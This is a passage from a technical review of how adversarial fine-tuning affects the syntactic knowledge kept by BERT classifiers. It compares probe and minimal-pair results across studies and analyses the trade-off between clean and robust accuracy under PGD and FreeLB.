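Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller, case-sensitive version of BERT on MR, SUBJ, AG News and DBpedia. For each dataset they trained one model normally and one with 20-step PGD, each for 6,000 updates on batches of 32 texts. They avoided sentence-pair tasks because attention between the two sentences would have complicated the analysis.

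Each result is an average over the ten checkpoints with the best clean accuracy in a single training run. Averaging smooths out fluctuations within the run, but it doesn't measure how much results would vary with a different random seed. As a rough guide, when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA five times with the same settings, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Chance could easily produce a gap of one point but is very unlikely to produce a gap of 20.

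The table covers the models trained on MR, a dataset of short film reviews. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the perturbation budget based on results from the dataset in the first two rows, so the comparison there favours the adversarial model. The next six rows come from BLiMP, and the last two are probes.

| Test | Pretrained BERT | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Difference in points |
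|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement (tuning collection) | 90.98% | 78.22% | 88.27% | 10.05 |
| Anaphora agreement (tuning collection) | 95.26% | 69.48% | 89.97% | 20.49 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 90.88% | 87.68% | 90.85% | 3.17 |
| Anaphora agreement | 97.15% | 89.90% | 95.50% | 5.60 |
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these books") | 98.35% | 92.81% | 97.55% | 4.74 |
| Irregular forms ("broke", "broken") | 97.20% | 85.23% | 95.15% | 9.92 |
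| Argument structure (which verbs take objects) | 81.61% | 74.39% | 75.74% | 1.35 |
| Island effects (limits on forming questions) | 76.40% | 75.96% | 81.63% | 5.67 |
| Part-of-speech labelling | 94.70% | 90.86% | 93.31% | 2.45 |
| Labelling grammatical relations | 92.07% | 87.53% | 90.32% | 2.79 |

The adversarial model is ahead in every row, and the two classifiers have almost the same clean accuracy (87.05% for the ordinary one and 86.94% for the adversarial one). On both tests in the tuning collection, adversarial training prevented nearly four-fifths of the loss that ordinary fine-tuning caused. The BLiMP results on agreement and irregular forms are similar or better, so the advantage doesn't come just from the tuning.

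Two rows fit the idea of preservation less well. On argument structure, adversarial training prevented less than a fifth of the loss. On island effects, the adversarial model beat the pretrained model by more than five points, which preserving knowledge alone can't explain.

The probes in the table are linear and use the vectors from each model's last layer. Ebrahimi and colleagues also used a probe to recover which word each word depends on, and the adversarial MR model beat the ordinary one by 7.6 points. To check whether the probe itself accounted for this result, they repeated the parsing test with nonlinear probes of increasing complexity. The adversarial model did better than the ordinary one at every level, and the pretrained model did better than both.

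The percentages in the paper's abstract are larger because they are relative gains. The "up to 38%" on anaphora agreement is the news classifier's 25.7-point advantage, and the "up to 11%" on parsing is the 7.6-point advantage on MR.

Altinisik and colleagues looked for similar effects in individual neurons. They trained BERT to label parts of speech, with and without embedding perturbations, and picked out the neurons most associated with each label. They then checked whether the words that most strongly activated those neurons had the matching label. Over the eight labels they report, 33 of 71 words matched after ordinary training and 48 of 73 after adversarial training with PGD. Matches rose from 2 of 15 to 6 of 10 for adjectives, for example, but fell from 5 of 5 to none of 5 for past-tense verbs. Because these models were trained on a grammatical task, the result is evidence about how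 adversarial training organises grammatical knowledge, but only indirect evidence about whether it prevents forgetting.

### Closeness to BERT's predictions

Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models' word predictions with those of the original BERT. They masked each word of the development texts in turn, had both models predict it, and averaged the symmetric KL divergence between the predictions. All the fine-tuned models drifted away from BERT as training went on, but the adversarially trained ones drifted less, except for the one trained on DBpedia with a single PGD step.

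The adversarial loss doesn't reward a model for staying close to BERT, so this finding is substantive. It also differs from what Dong and colleagues concluded from the growing distance between weights. As Shenfeld and colleagues found for larger models, divergence in outputs tracks forgetting better than distance in weights does.

Most of the loss of syntax occurred near the top of the network. BERT has twelve layers, and when Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a parsing probe on each, the eighth gave the best result in every model. At that layer, adversarial models led ordinary ones by at least one point, and the adversarial DBpedia model reached 86.3%, 1.4 points above the pretrained model. Accuracy dropped sharply over the final two layers, and the gap between adversarial and ordinary models was widest at the last.

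Much of the knowledge that seems forgotten at the output is therefore still present in the lower layers. The pretrained model's score also falls, from about 84.9% at the eighth layer to 79.3% at the twelfth, so some loss towards the top is normal for BERT. Fine-tuning makes the drop steeper because the upper layers specialise in the new task.

*Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022) also reports that ordinary fine-tuning to classify the sentiment of film reviews degrades syntactic structure, and that task accuracy may not reveal the damage. But overfitting for many more epochs did little further harm.

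### How a few words might crowd out the rest

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to the influence of individual words. In each layer of BERT, attention builds a word's new vector partly from a weighted average of information from all the words in the sentence. If "stunning" is enough to show that a film review is positive, fine-tuning can lead the model to give it a large weight in every word's average. The other words' vectors then hold more information about "stunning" and less about their own roles in the sentence. On this account, adversarial training limits how much any one word can dominate the others' vectors.

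They don't derive this last step mathematically, but a simple linear classifier makes it plausible. Suppose a review contains four favourable words, each contributing one unit of evidence, and the classifier's weights on them add up to 1. The score is 1 however the weight is distributed. If all of it is on one word, a perturbation of total length ε can lower the score by ε. If each word has a weight of ¼, the most it can lower the score is

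$$\varepsilon\sqrt{4\times(1/4)^2}=\varepsilon/2$$

Spreading the weight over four words halves the damage if the total length of the perturbation is limited, as it usually is in embedding-space training. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, where the adversary could change every feature at once, the best defence was to rely on a single feature.

But spreading influence doesn't by itself preserve grammar. A classifier that counts ten adjectives ignores sentence structure just as much as one that looks for a single adjective. The explanation must also assume that a model that keeps its words' vectors distinct will keep the relations between the words. Ebrahimi and colleagues offer three analyses in support.

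### Compressing a layer

If a few words dominate a sentence, the vectors of all its words should resemble one another and should compress with little loss. At a given layer, a text of 20 word pieces is a 20 × 768 matrix, with one row per word piece. Singular value decomposition expresses this matrix as a sum of simple matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. In each simple matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row. Keeping only the largest one therefore gives all the words the same vector, apart from its scale and sign.

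Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the largest one or two, passed the result to the next layer, and measured the classifier's accuracy. The adversarial models lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones, most visibly in the middle layers. An equal or smaller loss would have counted against the idea that adversarial models keep richer representations.

This is the only one of the three analyses that intervenes in the model. It shows that the adversarial classifiers depend causally on information that compression removes. That information may not be syntactic, since it could equally be evidence from several opinion words. Measuring accuracy on minimal pairs after compression, as well as label accuracy, would have tested this more directly. The intervention also doesn't show that richer representations are why grammar survived training.

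### Trees of influence

The second analysis measures how much each word affects the others. For every pair of words, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed how strongly a small change in word j's embedding changes the length of word i's vector at a given layer:

$$S_{ij}=\left\|\frac{\partial \|h_i\|}{\partial x_j}\right\|$$

Here x_j is the embedding and h_i is the vector at that layer. They made the word with the greatest total influence the root of a tree. They then used a standard algorithm to attach every other word to one parent so that the total influence across the tree was as large as possible.

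Averaged over the development texts, adversarial models had deeper trees with less branching than ordinary models at every layer. A tree's branching factor is the largest number of words attached to any one word. If nine words of a ten-word sentence all attach directly to the tenth, the tree has a depth of 1 and a branching factor of 9. If each word attaches to the one before, the depth is 9 and the branching factor is 1. In three film-review examples, the ordinary model attached every other word directly to "tentative", "stunning" or "price", while the adversarial model's trees had depths of 2, 3 and 2.

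Tree depth differed between the two kinds of model, as the explanation requires, but this is only a correlation, because nobody changed the shape of the trees to see whether grammar changed with it. Depth is also a weak sign of syntax. The deepest possible tree is a chain, which would describe most English sentences poorly. Ebrahimi and colleagues deliberately did not score their trees against linguists' analyses, so even the deeper trees may be wrong.

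*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that even probes trained to recover real sentence structure fail to explain how well models do on minimal pairs. Similarly, adversarial training made trees deeper on DBpedia too, but the adversarially trained and ordinarily fine-tuned models did about equally well on minimal pairs. That may be because ordinary fine-tuning on DBpedia had done little damage.

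### The largest Laplacian eigenvalue

The tree algorithm discards all but the strongest connections, so a small change in influence can alter a tree's shape. The third analysis uses the whole network of influences. Ebrahimi and colleagues scaled the influences on each word to add up to 1, then added the influences in both directions to get a single weight for each pair of words. If A is the matrix of these weights and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the graph's Laplacian is

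$$L=D-A$$

Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, limits how much connection weight can run between two groups of words. However n words are split, that weight is at most nλ_max/4. When a few words dominate, separating them from the rest cuts most of the connections, so λ_max tends to be large.

With ten words again, if all of them influence one another equally, each pair has a weight of 2/9 and λ_max is 10 × 2/9 ≈ 2.2. If the only influence is between one word and each of the other nine, in equal amounts, each of the nine connections has a weight of 10/9 and λ_max is 10 × 10/9 ≈ 11.1. The total weight is 10 in both cases, so λ_max differs only because of how the influence is distributed.

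The ordinary models had larger eigenvalues than the adversarial ones, which stayed closer to pretrained BERT. On every dataset except DBpedia, the fine-tuned models moved further from BERT in the last three layers, where parsing also suffered most. Dominance by a few words would have been a poor explanation for lost syntax if the adversarial models or pretrained BERT had also had such large eigenvalues.

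This is also a correlation, and it isn't independent of the tree analysis, because both start from the same influence scores. Those scores are gradients with respect to the embeddings, and adversarial training makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the embeddings. So it could spread influence more evenly across words whether or not it affected grammar. A stronger test would limit the dominance of single words by some other means and check whether the model retained its grammar. Comparing PGD with random noise, as Aghajanyan and colleagues did for task accuracy, would show whether searching for the worst-case perturbation matters.

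### Whether these models resist attack

Ebrahimi and colleagues shuffle words and compress layers, but they don't attack their models with TextFooler or any other search for misleading inputs, and they report no robust accuracy. Their study therefore shows preserved syntax, but not that the defence works.

Embedding-space training doesn't guarantee robustness to attack, as the three-step PGD models of Altinisik and colleagues showed. However, *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) reports that FreeLB with more steps and a larger search region beat other defences against word substitution, and also raised clean accuracy on AG News by 0.6%. The 20-step models of Ebrahimi and colleagues may have gained some of that resistance, but confirming this would require attacking the same models that were tested on grammar.

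## Which model to compare with, and what the grammar tests measure

Whether adversarial training makes a model capture less grammar depends on the model chosen for comparison. Fine-tuning BERT as a classifier changes it even without adversarial training, so an adversarially trained classifier may capture less grammar than the pretrained model but more than an ordinarily fine-tuned one. For a developer who needs a classifier anyway, the ordinarily fine-tuned model is the right comparison because it isolates the effect of adversarial training. The pretrained model is the better comparison for someone who wants to reuse the encoder (everything below the classification layer) for another purpose.

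### What ordinary fine-tuning does to grammar

Estimates of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning vary widely. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found very little. They fine-tuned BERT on the inference dataset MNLI and on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, then trained probes on the frozen models. The pretrained model scored 95.5 on labelling grammatical relations. Fine-tuning on MNLI lowered this score by 0.5 points and fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered it by 2.5, while a BERT with random weights scored 18.2 points below the pretrained model. Repeating the fine-tuning with another random seed moved scores by about 0.7 points. They concluded that fine-tuning did not cause catastrophic forgetting and that, for these two tasks, it mostly changed the top layers.

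Fine-tuning on film reviews seems to do more harm. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained probes to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. After fine-tuning on the film reviews in SST-2, the probes' accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points in BERT's upper six layers and 1.0 point in the lower ones, and by 7.2 points in RoBERTa's upper layers. These probes used only the vector at the marker in front of the text. When probes used the average of all the words' vectors instead, the upper-layer losses were 3.2 points for BERT and 4.9 for RoBERTa.

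*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) compared BERT and RoBERTa with XLNet, another language model of the same period. BERT kept its information about parts of speech and phrases up to the ninth layer on most tasks, then lost some of it, with one of the larger drops on SST-2. The decline began around the fifth layer in RoBERTa and XLNet, and probe accuracy eventually fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

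Much of this lost information has moved elsewhere in the network. Durrani and colleagues also ranked all the network's neurons by how useful they are for labelling parts of speech. Using only the top 5%, a probe scored 96.7% on pretrained RoBERTa and 95.6% after fine-tuning on SST-2. Using the bottom 5%, it scored 95.3% before fine-tuning and 60.4% after. The pretrained network apparently holds many copies of the same information, and fine-tuning removes the extra ones, mainly from the upper layers. The sentiment classifier hardly depends on those layers. Removing RoBERTa's top six layers lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 8.5 points for the bottom six.

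Fine-tuning also affects some kinds of linguistic knowledge more than others. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) reports a general loss of precision across 68 probing tasks after BERT was fine-tuned to identify a writer's native language. In *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (2024), sensitivity to word order deteriorated during fine-tuning, while the encoding of verb tense fluctuated.

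### How much of the loss adversarial training avoids

Ebrahimi and colleagues report parsing scores for all three kinds of model, which makes it possible to use both comparisons at once. On the last layer of pretrained BERT, their parsing probe gets 79.29% of words right. If P is this score, O the score after ordinary fine-tuning and A the score after adversarial training, the share of the loss that adversarial training avoids is

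$$\frac{A-O}{P-O}$$

For the film-review models this is (74.19 − 66.59) / (79.29 − 66.59) = 7.60 / 12.70, or 60%.

| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Points lost, ordinary | Points lost, adversarial | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 66.59% | 74.19% | 12.70 | 5.10 | 60% |
| AG News | 69.74% | 73.97% | 9.55 | 5.32 | 44% |
| SUBJ | 72.73% | 74.78% | 6.56 | 4.51 | 31% |
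| DBpedia | 74.85% | 76.39% | 4.44 | 2.90 | 35% |

Both sides can therefore be partly right. An adversarially trained model loses three to five points on syntax relative to the pretrained one, but an ordinarily fine-tuned model loses more. The scores don't support the stronger claim of Dong and colleagues that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget more than ordinary fine-tuning does. They don't refute it for Dong and colleagues' method either, because that method trains against word substitutions and the models scored here were trained on perturbed embeddings.

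The losses from adversarial training are fairly similar across the four datasets, while those from ordinary fine-tuning vary almost threefold. Adversarial training avoids a high share of the loss on MR mainly because ordinary fine-tuning caused such a large loss there.

The smaller shares are also uncertain because each model comes from a single training run. If retraining changed each score by about 0.7 points, as in Merchant and colleagues' experiments, the difference between two models would typically vary by about one point. The DBpedia gap of 1.54 points could then easily be 0.5 or 2.5, and the share could be anywhere from 12% to 57%. The gaps on MR and AG News are too large for a one-point change to matter much.

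The result also depends on the layer. At the eighth layer, the adversarial DBpedia model parsed better than pretrained BERT, so by this measure it had not lost linguistic competence.

The number of passes through the training data may also have affected the results. Every model trained for 6,000 updates of 32 texts, or 192,000 texts in all, which is roughly 20 passes through MR or SUBJ, 1.6 through AG News and a third of one through DBpedia. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022) warns that dataset size strongly affects probing results after fine-tuning, which makes comparisons between tasks unreliable. Size can't explain all the differences between tasks here, because MR and SUBJ are about equally large and the loss from ordinary fine-tuning was nearly twice as large on MR.

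Twenty passes is a lot, though. Mosbach and colleagues used one pass for SST-2 and saw no significant improvement from more. An ordinary film-review model that stopped early would be a useful third comparison, because it might have reached the same clean accuracy and kept more syntax. But the benefit may be small, since *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* reports that long overfitting on film reviews did little further damage to syntax.

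### An old prediction layer on a changed encoder

The minimal-pair test has a weakness for any fine-tuned model because it scores the two candidate words with BERT's original language-modelling layer. Pretraining adapted this layer and the encoder to each other, but fine-tuning changes the encoder without updating the layer.

Suppose that the vector at a blank is (1, 0) when the subject is plural and (−1, 0) when it is singular, and that the prediction layer uses the first number as its score for "themselves". If fine-tuning turns these vectors into (0, 1) and (0, −1), the layer gives "themselves" a score of 0 in both cases and cannot distinguish them. The vectors are still as far apart as before, so a new layer that used the second number would make no mistakes. A low score on minimal pairs can therefore mean either that the model has lost the distinction or that its vectors still contain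 the distinction in a form the old layer does not use.

A simpler mismatch could have a similar effect. If fine-tuning shifted all the vectors so that the old layer always scored "themselves" above "herself", the model would fail every pair where "herself" is correct, even if its vectors still separated singular from plural perfectly.

Mosbach and colleagues built the same combination, a fine-tuned encoder with the original prediction layer on top, and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts words less well. It rose after fine-tuning on SST-2, and rose less after fine-tuning on CoLA, the dataset of grammaticality judgements. They then replaced the fine-tuned layers with the pretrained ones, starting from the top, and found that the last layers were responsible for the increase.

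The CoLA result is more informative because learning to judge grammar worsened BERT's word predictions but made swapped words easier to detect from its upper layers, by 4.7 points with the marker's vector and 1.5 with the average of all words. So worse predictions through the old layer don't imply worse grammar. Mosbach and colleagues also wrote that the perplexity results can't show whether the changes helped or harmed the encoding of linguistic knowledge.

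Some of the minimal-pair scores are also hard to interpret as amounts of retained knowledge. On island effects (limits on forming questions), pretrained BERT scored 76.40%. It scored 84.40% after Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way to separate opinion from fact. With 1,000 pairs, the eight-point gain is unlikely to be chance, and the model is also unlikely to have learned these limits from film snippets labelled as opinion or fact. It seems more plausible that fine-tuning changed how the old layer ranks particular words.

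A mismatch between the encoder and the old prediction layer would also favour the adversarial models. Their word predictions stayed closer to BERT's than those of ordinary models did, so the old layer should suit them better. The closeness of their predictions and their success on minimal pairs both depend on that layer, so they are partly the same finding. One remedy would be to freeze each encoder, train a new prediction layer on ordinary text, and repeat the minimal-pair tests. If the ordinary model then matched the adversarial one, its encoder had kept the grammatical information.

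The results also cover just six of BLiMP's twelve areas of grammar, because Ebrahimi and colleagues used only categories on which pretrained BERT scored at least 70% and that had at least 1,000 usable pairs. The 70% threshold is sensible because a test for forgetting has to use grammar the model had already learned.

### Whether a probe finds grammar or learns it

A probe avoids the mismatch because the researcher trains it separately on each model's vectors. In the example with rotated vectors, the probe would learn to use the second number. The adversarial models scored higher than the ordinary ones in all twelve linear-probe comparisons that Ebrahimi and colleagues report (three tasks on four datasets), so an unsuitable prediction layer can't account for the whole difference.

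But a probe trained on labelled examples may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. For part-of-speech labelling, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. "Dog" might get label 17 wherever it occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

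$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo, a language model older than BERT, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. The same problem can arise when a probe has to find the word that another word depends on. On that task, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real sentence structure and 93.0% on random attachments.

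Using the same probe on two sets of vectors doesn't remove the difficulty. Hewitt and Liang found that probes identified parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because its vectors made it easier to identify each word.

Something similar could explain part of the advantage of adversarial training. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning lets a few words dominate the vectors of all the others. That would make each word's identity harder to recover. Since most words have one usual part of speech, a probe would label them less accurately even if the vectors held as much sentence structure as before. Running a control task on both models would test this. If the ordinary model trailed the adversarially trained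 one by as much on random labels as on real ones, it would mainly have lost information about word identity.

Ebrahimi and colleagues instead varied the probe's complexity by limiting the rank of its weight matrix (the number of independent directions it can use in the vectors). The models stayed in the same order at every limit, so their order doesn't depend on the probe's capacity. It could still depend on word identity, which helps both simple and complex probes.

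Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as a baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve a control task is to memorise each word's label, which makes the task a poor imitation of grammar.

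*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, so it looked like the least selective probe in the study. The study's other tests suggested otherwise. A low selectivity score is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but researchers should confirm that doubt with a second kind of test.

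### Whether probe scores predict behaviour

If probes and minimal pairs both measured a model's grammar, models that did well on one should do well on the other. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tests this on 32 pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained three kinds of syntax probe on newspaper sentences. One of them, the structural probe, learns a linear transformation that makes the squared distance between two words' vectors match the number of steps between them in the sentence's tree. The researchers then applied the probes, at each model's best layer, to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and used the parsing scores to predict the model's accuracy on the minimal pairs.

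The prediction failed. Scores from the structural probe accounted for about 5% of the variation between models (p = 0.117), and scores from a probe that picks each word's parent accounted for none. When the researchers divided BLiMP into 13 phenomena, only anaphora agreement was significantly related to parsing, and only for two of the three probes.

Even that relation is doubtful. The researchers also trained a control probe to recover similarities of meaning between words with the same part of speech. This task shouldn't involve syntax, yet the probe's scores significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms.

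They then checked, for individual sentences in four difficult test sets, whether the structural probe found the one link that the pair depends on, such as the link between a verb and its subject. In three of the four sets, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model passed the pair in only 40–60% of cases for most models. Two unrelated coin tosses agree 50% of the time. Only eight of the 67 sets in BLiMP had at least five models whose parses were significantly better for the pairs they passed than for the pairs they failed.

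This weakens the inference from a parsing score to grammatical behaviour, but it doesn't transfer directly to fine-tuning. The 32 models differ in design, size and training data, and any of these differences could hide a relation. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare versions of one model, some of which have lost a good deal. Among their eight fine-tuned models, the published scores for parsing and for anaphora agreement on the tuning collection correlate at 0.87. The correlation for subject–verb agreement is 0.70, but it depends entirely on the ordinary film-review model and is −0.41 without it.

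Eight models that share four datasets are too few for precise estimates, but anaphora agreement is the exception in both studies. It is also the test on which adversarial training had its largest advantage, so two kinds of measurement support this part of the evidence for preserved syntax. The evidence on subject–verb agreement is weaker.

### Whether the classifier uses the grammar it keeps

Neither test shows that a classifier uses grammar when it labels a text. Rocchetti and Ferrara describe a method that can, iterative nullspace projection, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*. A researcher trains a linear probe to find a property in the model's vectors, removes the direction that the probe relies on, and repeats until no linear probe can find the property. If the model's predictions then change, it was using the property. In a variant,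 the researcher moves the vector for "cat" towards the plural. If the model then prefers "are" to "is" in "The cat that chased the dog ___ sleeping", it was using grammatical number.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also make a larger claim, that preserving syntax is the key to the success of adversarial training. But Merchant and colleagues point out that fine-tuned models often label texts by shallow cues, even though the syntax remains available in their vectors. If a classifier ignores the syntax it preserves, that syntax can't explain a gain in accuracy. One could test the claim by removing syntactic information from adversarially and normally trained classifiers and comparing how much accuracy each loses on clean text.

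The closest evidence so far comes from shuffling the words of each text, which needs neither a probe nor the old prediction layer. On SUBJ, shuffling lowered accuracy from 96.76% to 81.21% for the ordinary classifier and from 96.47% to 72.62% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained classifier also lost more on the other three datasets, though on DBpedia the difference was less than one point. So adversarially trained classifiers depend more on word order. That may be because they use sentence structure, but it could equally be because they use short phrases such as "not good", which shuffling also breaks up.

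### Syntax when words change

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured syntax on unaltered sentences, but a defended model has to cope with altered ones. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* tests syntactic probes on sentences whose words have changed but whose structure should stay the same. The researchers replaced up to three words per sentence with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and favoured versions that an automatic parser analysed the same way as the original. Of several such versions, they kept the one that did the most damage.

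With two replacements, a probe on BERT's last layer lost 16 points on recovering the links in the sentence's syntax tree and 50 points on identifying the tree's root, usually the main verb. GloVe, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, lost 24 and 44 points respectively. With three replacements, every model recovered less than half as many correct links as before. Overall, BERT's syntax held up no better than that of vectors that don't depend on context.

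Some of this fragility comes from the tests rather than the language models. Some replacements make the sentence ungrammatical, as when "Drs. Ali work wonders" becomes "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders". The probes were also large, with three layers and around 10 million parameters, and Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that such probes can memorise words. A probe that had learned which words usually depend on "work" would fail on "oeuvre" even if the language model's vectors represented the sentence's structure well.

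These experiments used pretrained models, apart from one fine-tuned on film reviews, and none had a defence. Running the same test on Ebrahimi and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained models would show whether adversarial training keeps syntax stable under the kind of changes attackers make. A model could keep its parses of clean text but lose them when an attacker changes the text.

### Neurons for parts of speech

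Altinisik and colleagues analysed neurons in models trained to label parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated newspaper text. They counted words that matched a neuron's label, and argue from these counts that embedding-space training produces more specialised neurons and that this helps explain its better clean accuracy on film reviews.

Matches rose from 13% to 60% for adjectives. Across the other seven labels, they rose from 31 of 56 words (55%) to 42 of 63 (67%), and with counts this small, that rise could well be chance. The words for a given label also come from the same five neurons, so they are not independent observations.

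The lists of words are more informative than the percentages. For past-tense verbs, the ordinary model's neurons responded to words such as "restored", "bothered" and "began". After PGD, the number of matches fell from five to none, but the words the neurons responded to were "expire", "face", "become", "exist" and "disagree". These are all verbs in their base form, so the neurons still responded to verbs, but no longer to the past tense.

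In a second analysis, more specialised neurons did not correspond to better predictions. Altinisik and colleagues predicted the labels from only the ten highest-ranked neurons, and the score was 34.2% with ordinary training, 35.3% with PGD, and 38.6% with a related method that penalises changes in prediction. The related method scored highest even though it had fewer matching words than PGD.

It also isn't clear that specialisation is a good sign. Durrani and colleagues found that grammatical information became concentrated in fewer neurons in RoBERTa and XLNet, which lost the most of it in their upper layers, and stayed spread out in BERT, which lost the least. Altinisik and colleagues didn't include pretrained BERT in the comparison, so their analysis can't show whether either kind of training made the model lose grammatical information.

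## How the size of the perturbation changes the cost

Adversarial training with a tiny perturbation budget produces almost the same model as ordinary fine-tuning, while with a huge budget the model may learn nothing. Studies that found gains from adversarial training may therefore have used different budgets from those that found losses.

### Clean and robust accuracy as the steps grow

In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 using PGD and FreeLB, with step sizes α between 0.01 and 0.07. Larger steps raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, until training no longer converged. PGD reached higher robust accuracy than FreeLB but lost much more clean accuracy, and it failed to converge at some step sizes where FreeLB still converged.

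The experiments at a step size of 0.04 also covered IMDB, AG News and QNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The table shows accuracy on clean texts and under the TextFooler attack.

| Dataset | Clean: ordinary | Clean: PGD | Clean: FreeLB | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: PGD | Attacked: FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.32% | 89.11% | 92.20% | 8.14% | 12.96% | 9.98% |
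| QNLI | 90.60% | 87.00% | 89.60% | 8.80% | 11.30% | 14.40% |
| IMDB | 91.21% | 90.43% | 92.14% | 24.48% | 26.31% | 27.50% |
| AG News | 91.90% | 90.82% | 91.20% | 20.50% | 37.20% | 32.33% |

PGD lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 3.6 points, but the gains in accuracy under attack varied widely. On AG News, clean accuracy fell 1.1 points and accuracy under attack rose 16.7, while on QNLI clean accuracy fell 3.6 points and accuracy under attack rose only 2.5.

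Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that existing methods can hardly improve robustness without hurting clean accuracy, but in their experiments FreeLB improved both on IMDB. On SST-2, FreeLB lowered clean accuracy by 0.12 points, or one of the 872 test sentences, while PGD lowered it by 28 sentences.

### Adversarial loss as a penalty on the gradient

To explain the pattern, Zhu, Liu and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion to split the adversarial loss into a clean part and a part that depends on the perturbation. The expansion estimates how much a function changes over a short step by multiplying its slope by the step.

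Let g_t be the gradient of the loss just before step t. If the step is δ_t = αg_t, the loss rises by about

$$\delta_t\cdot g_t=\frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{\alpha}$$

Adding up k steps gives

$$L(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k)\;\approx\;L(x)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|\delta_t\|^2\;=\;L(x)+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|g_t\|^2$$

Replacing δ_t with αg_t gives the last form. PGD therefore behaves like ordinary training with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which is larger when a small change in the embeddings would quickly raise the model's loss. Taking bigger steps or more of them increases this penalty.

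FreeLB averages the losses after each of the k steps. Step i contributes only to the losses from step i onward, so its weight is (k − i + 1)/k. If the steps are equally long, the weights add up to (k + 1)/2, compared with k for PGD. With ten steps, the penalty has a weight of 5.5 in FreeLB and 10 in PGD.

Suppose the clean loss is 0.20, the gradient has a constant length of 0.5, and α is 0.04. Each step then adds 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, so ten steps give a loss of 0.30 with PGD and 0.255 with FreeLB. By this formula, FreeLB with steps of 0.04 is about as strong as PGD with steps of 0.022. So when the two are compared at the same step size, PGD is the stronger treatment.

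### What the derivation leaves out

The expansion ignores the curvature of the loss, so its error grows with the square of the step length. The formula is therefore least reliable for large steps, which is where training fails. Zhu, Liu and colleagues plotted the real and approximate loss during training on SST-2 and found a close match, but this doesn't test their explanation of why large perturbations stop training from converging.

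They also leave out the projection, which matters little if the steps never reach the limit ε. But Ebrahimi and colleagues took 20 steps, each a fifth of ε long, which in a straight line would have covered four times ε. The formula would count all of that distance, although most of it lies outside the limit.

The most serious omission is normalisation, which gives every PGD step the length α. Putting that into the formula turns the penalty into kα²/α = kα, a constant that training can't reduce because it doesn't depend on the model. Repeating the expansion with normalised steps gives

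$$L(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k)\;\approx\;L(x)+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|g_t\|$$

The penalty now applies to the gradient's length instead of its squared length. The weights are still 10 and 5.5, so the comparison between PGD and FreeLB still holds. In the example, each step now adds 0.02 to the loss, which becomes 0.40 for PGD and 0.31 for FreeLB.

This version also suggests one way training could collapse. A two-class classifier that gives each label a probability of 50%, whatever the text, has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 and no gradient to penalise. In the example, a useful classifier has a higher total loss than this once the steps add up to a length of about 1. Training would first push a real model towards a smaller gradient, so the length of 1 is only illustrative.

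A mild penalty on sensitivity can reduce overfitting and so raise clean accuracy, which is measured on new texts. The decomposition therefore doesn't prove that clean accuracy must fall at every strength, even though Zhu, Liu and colleagues attribute clean accuracy to the clean term and robustness to the gradient term.

### How much adaptive weighting recovers

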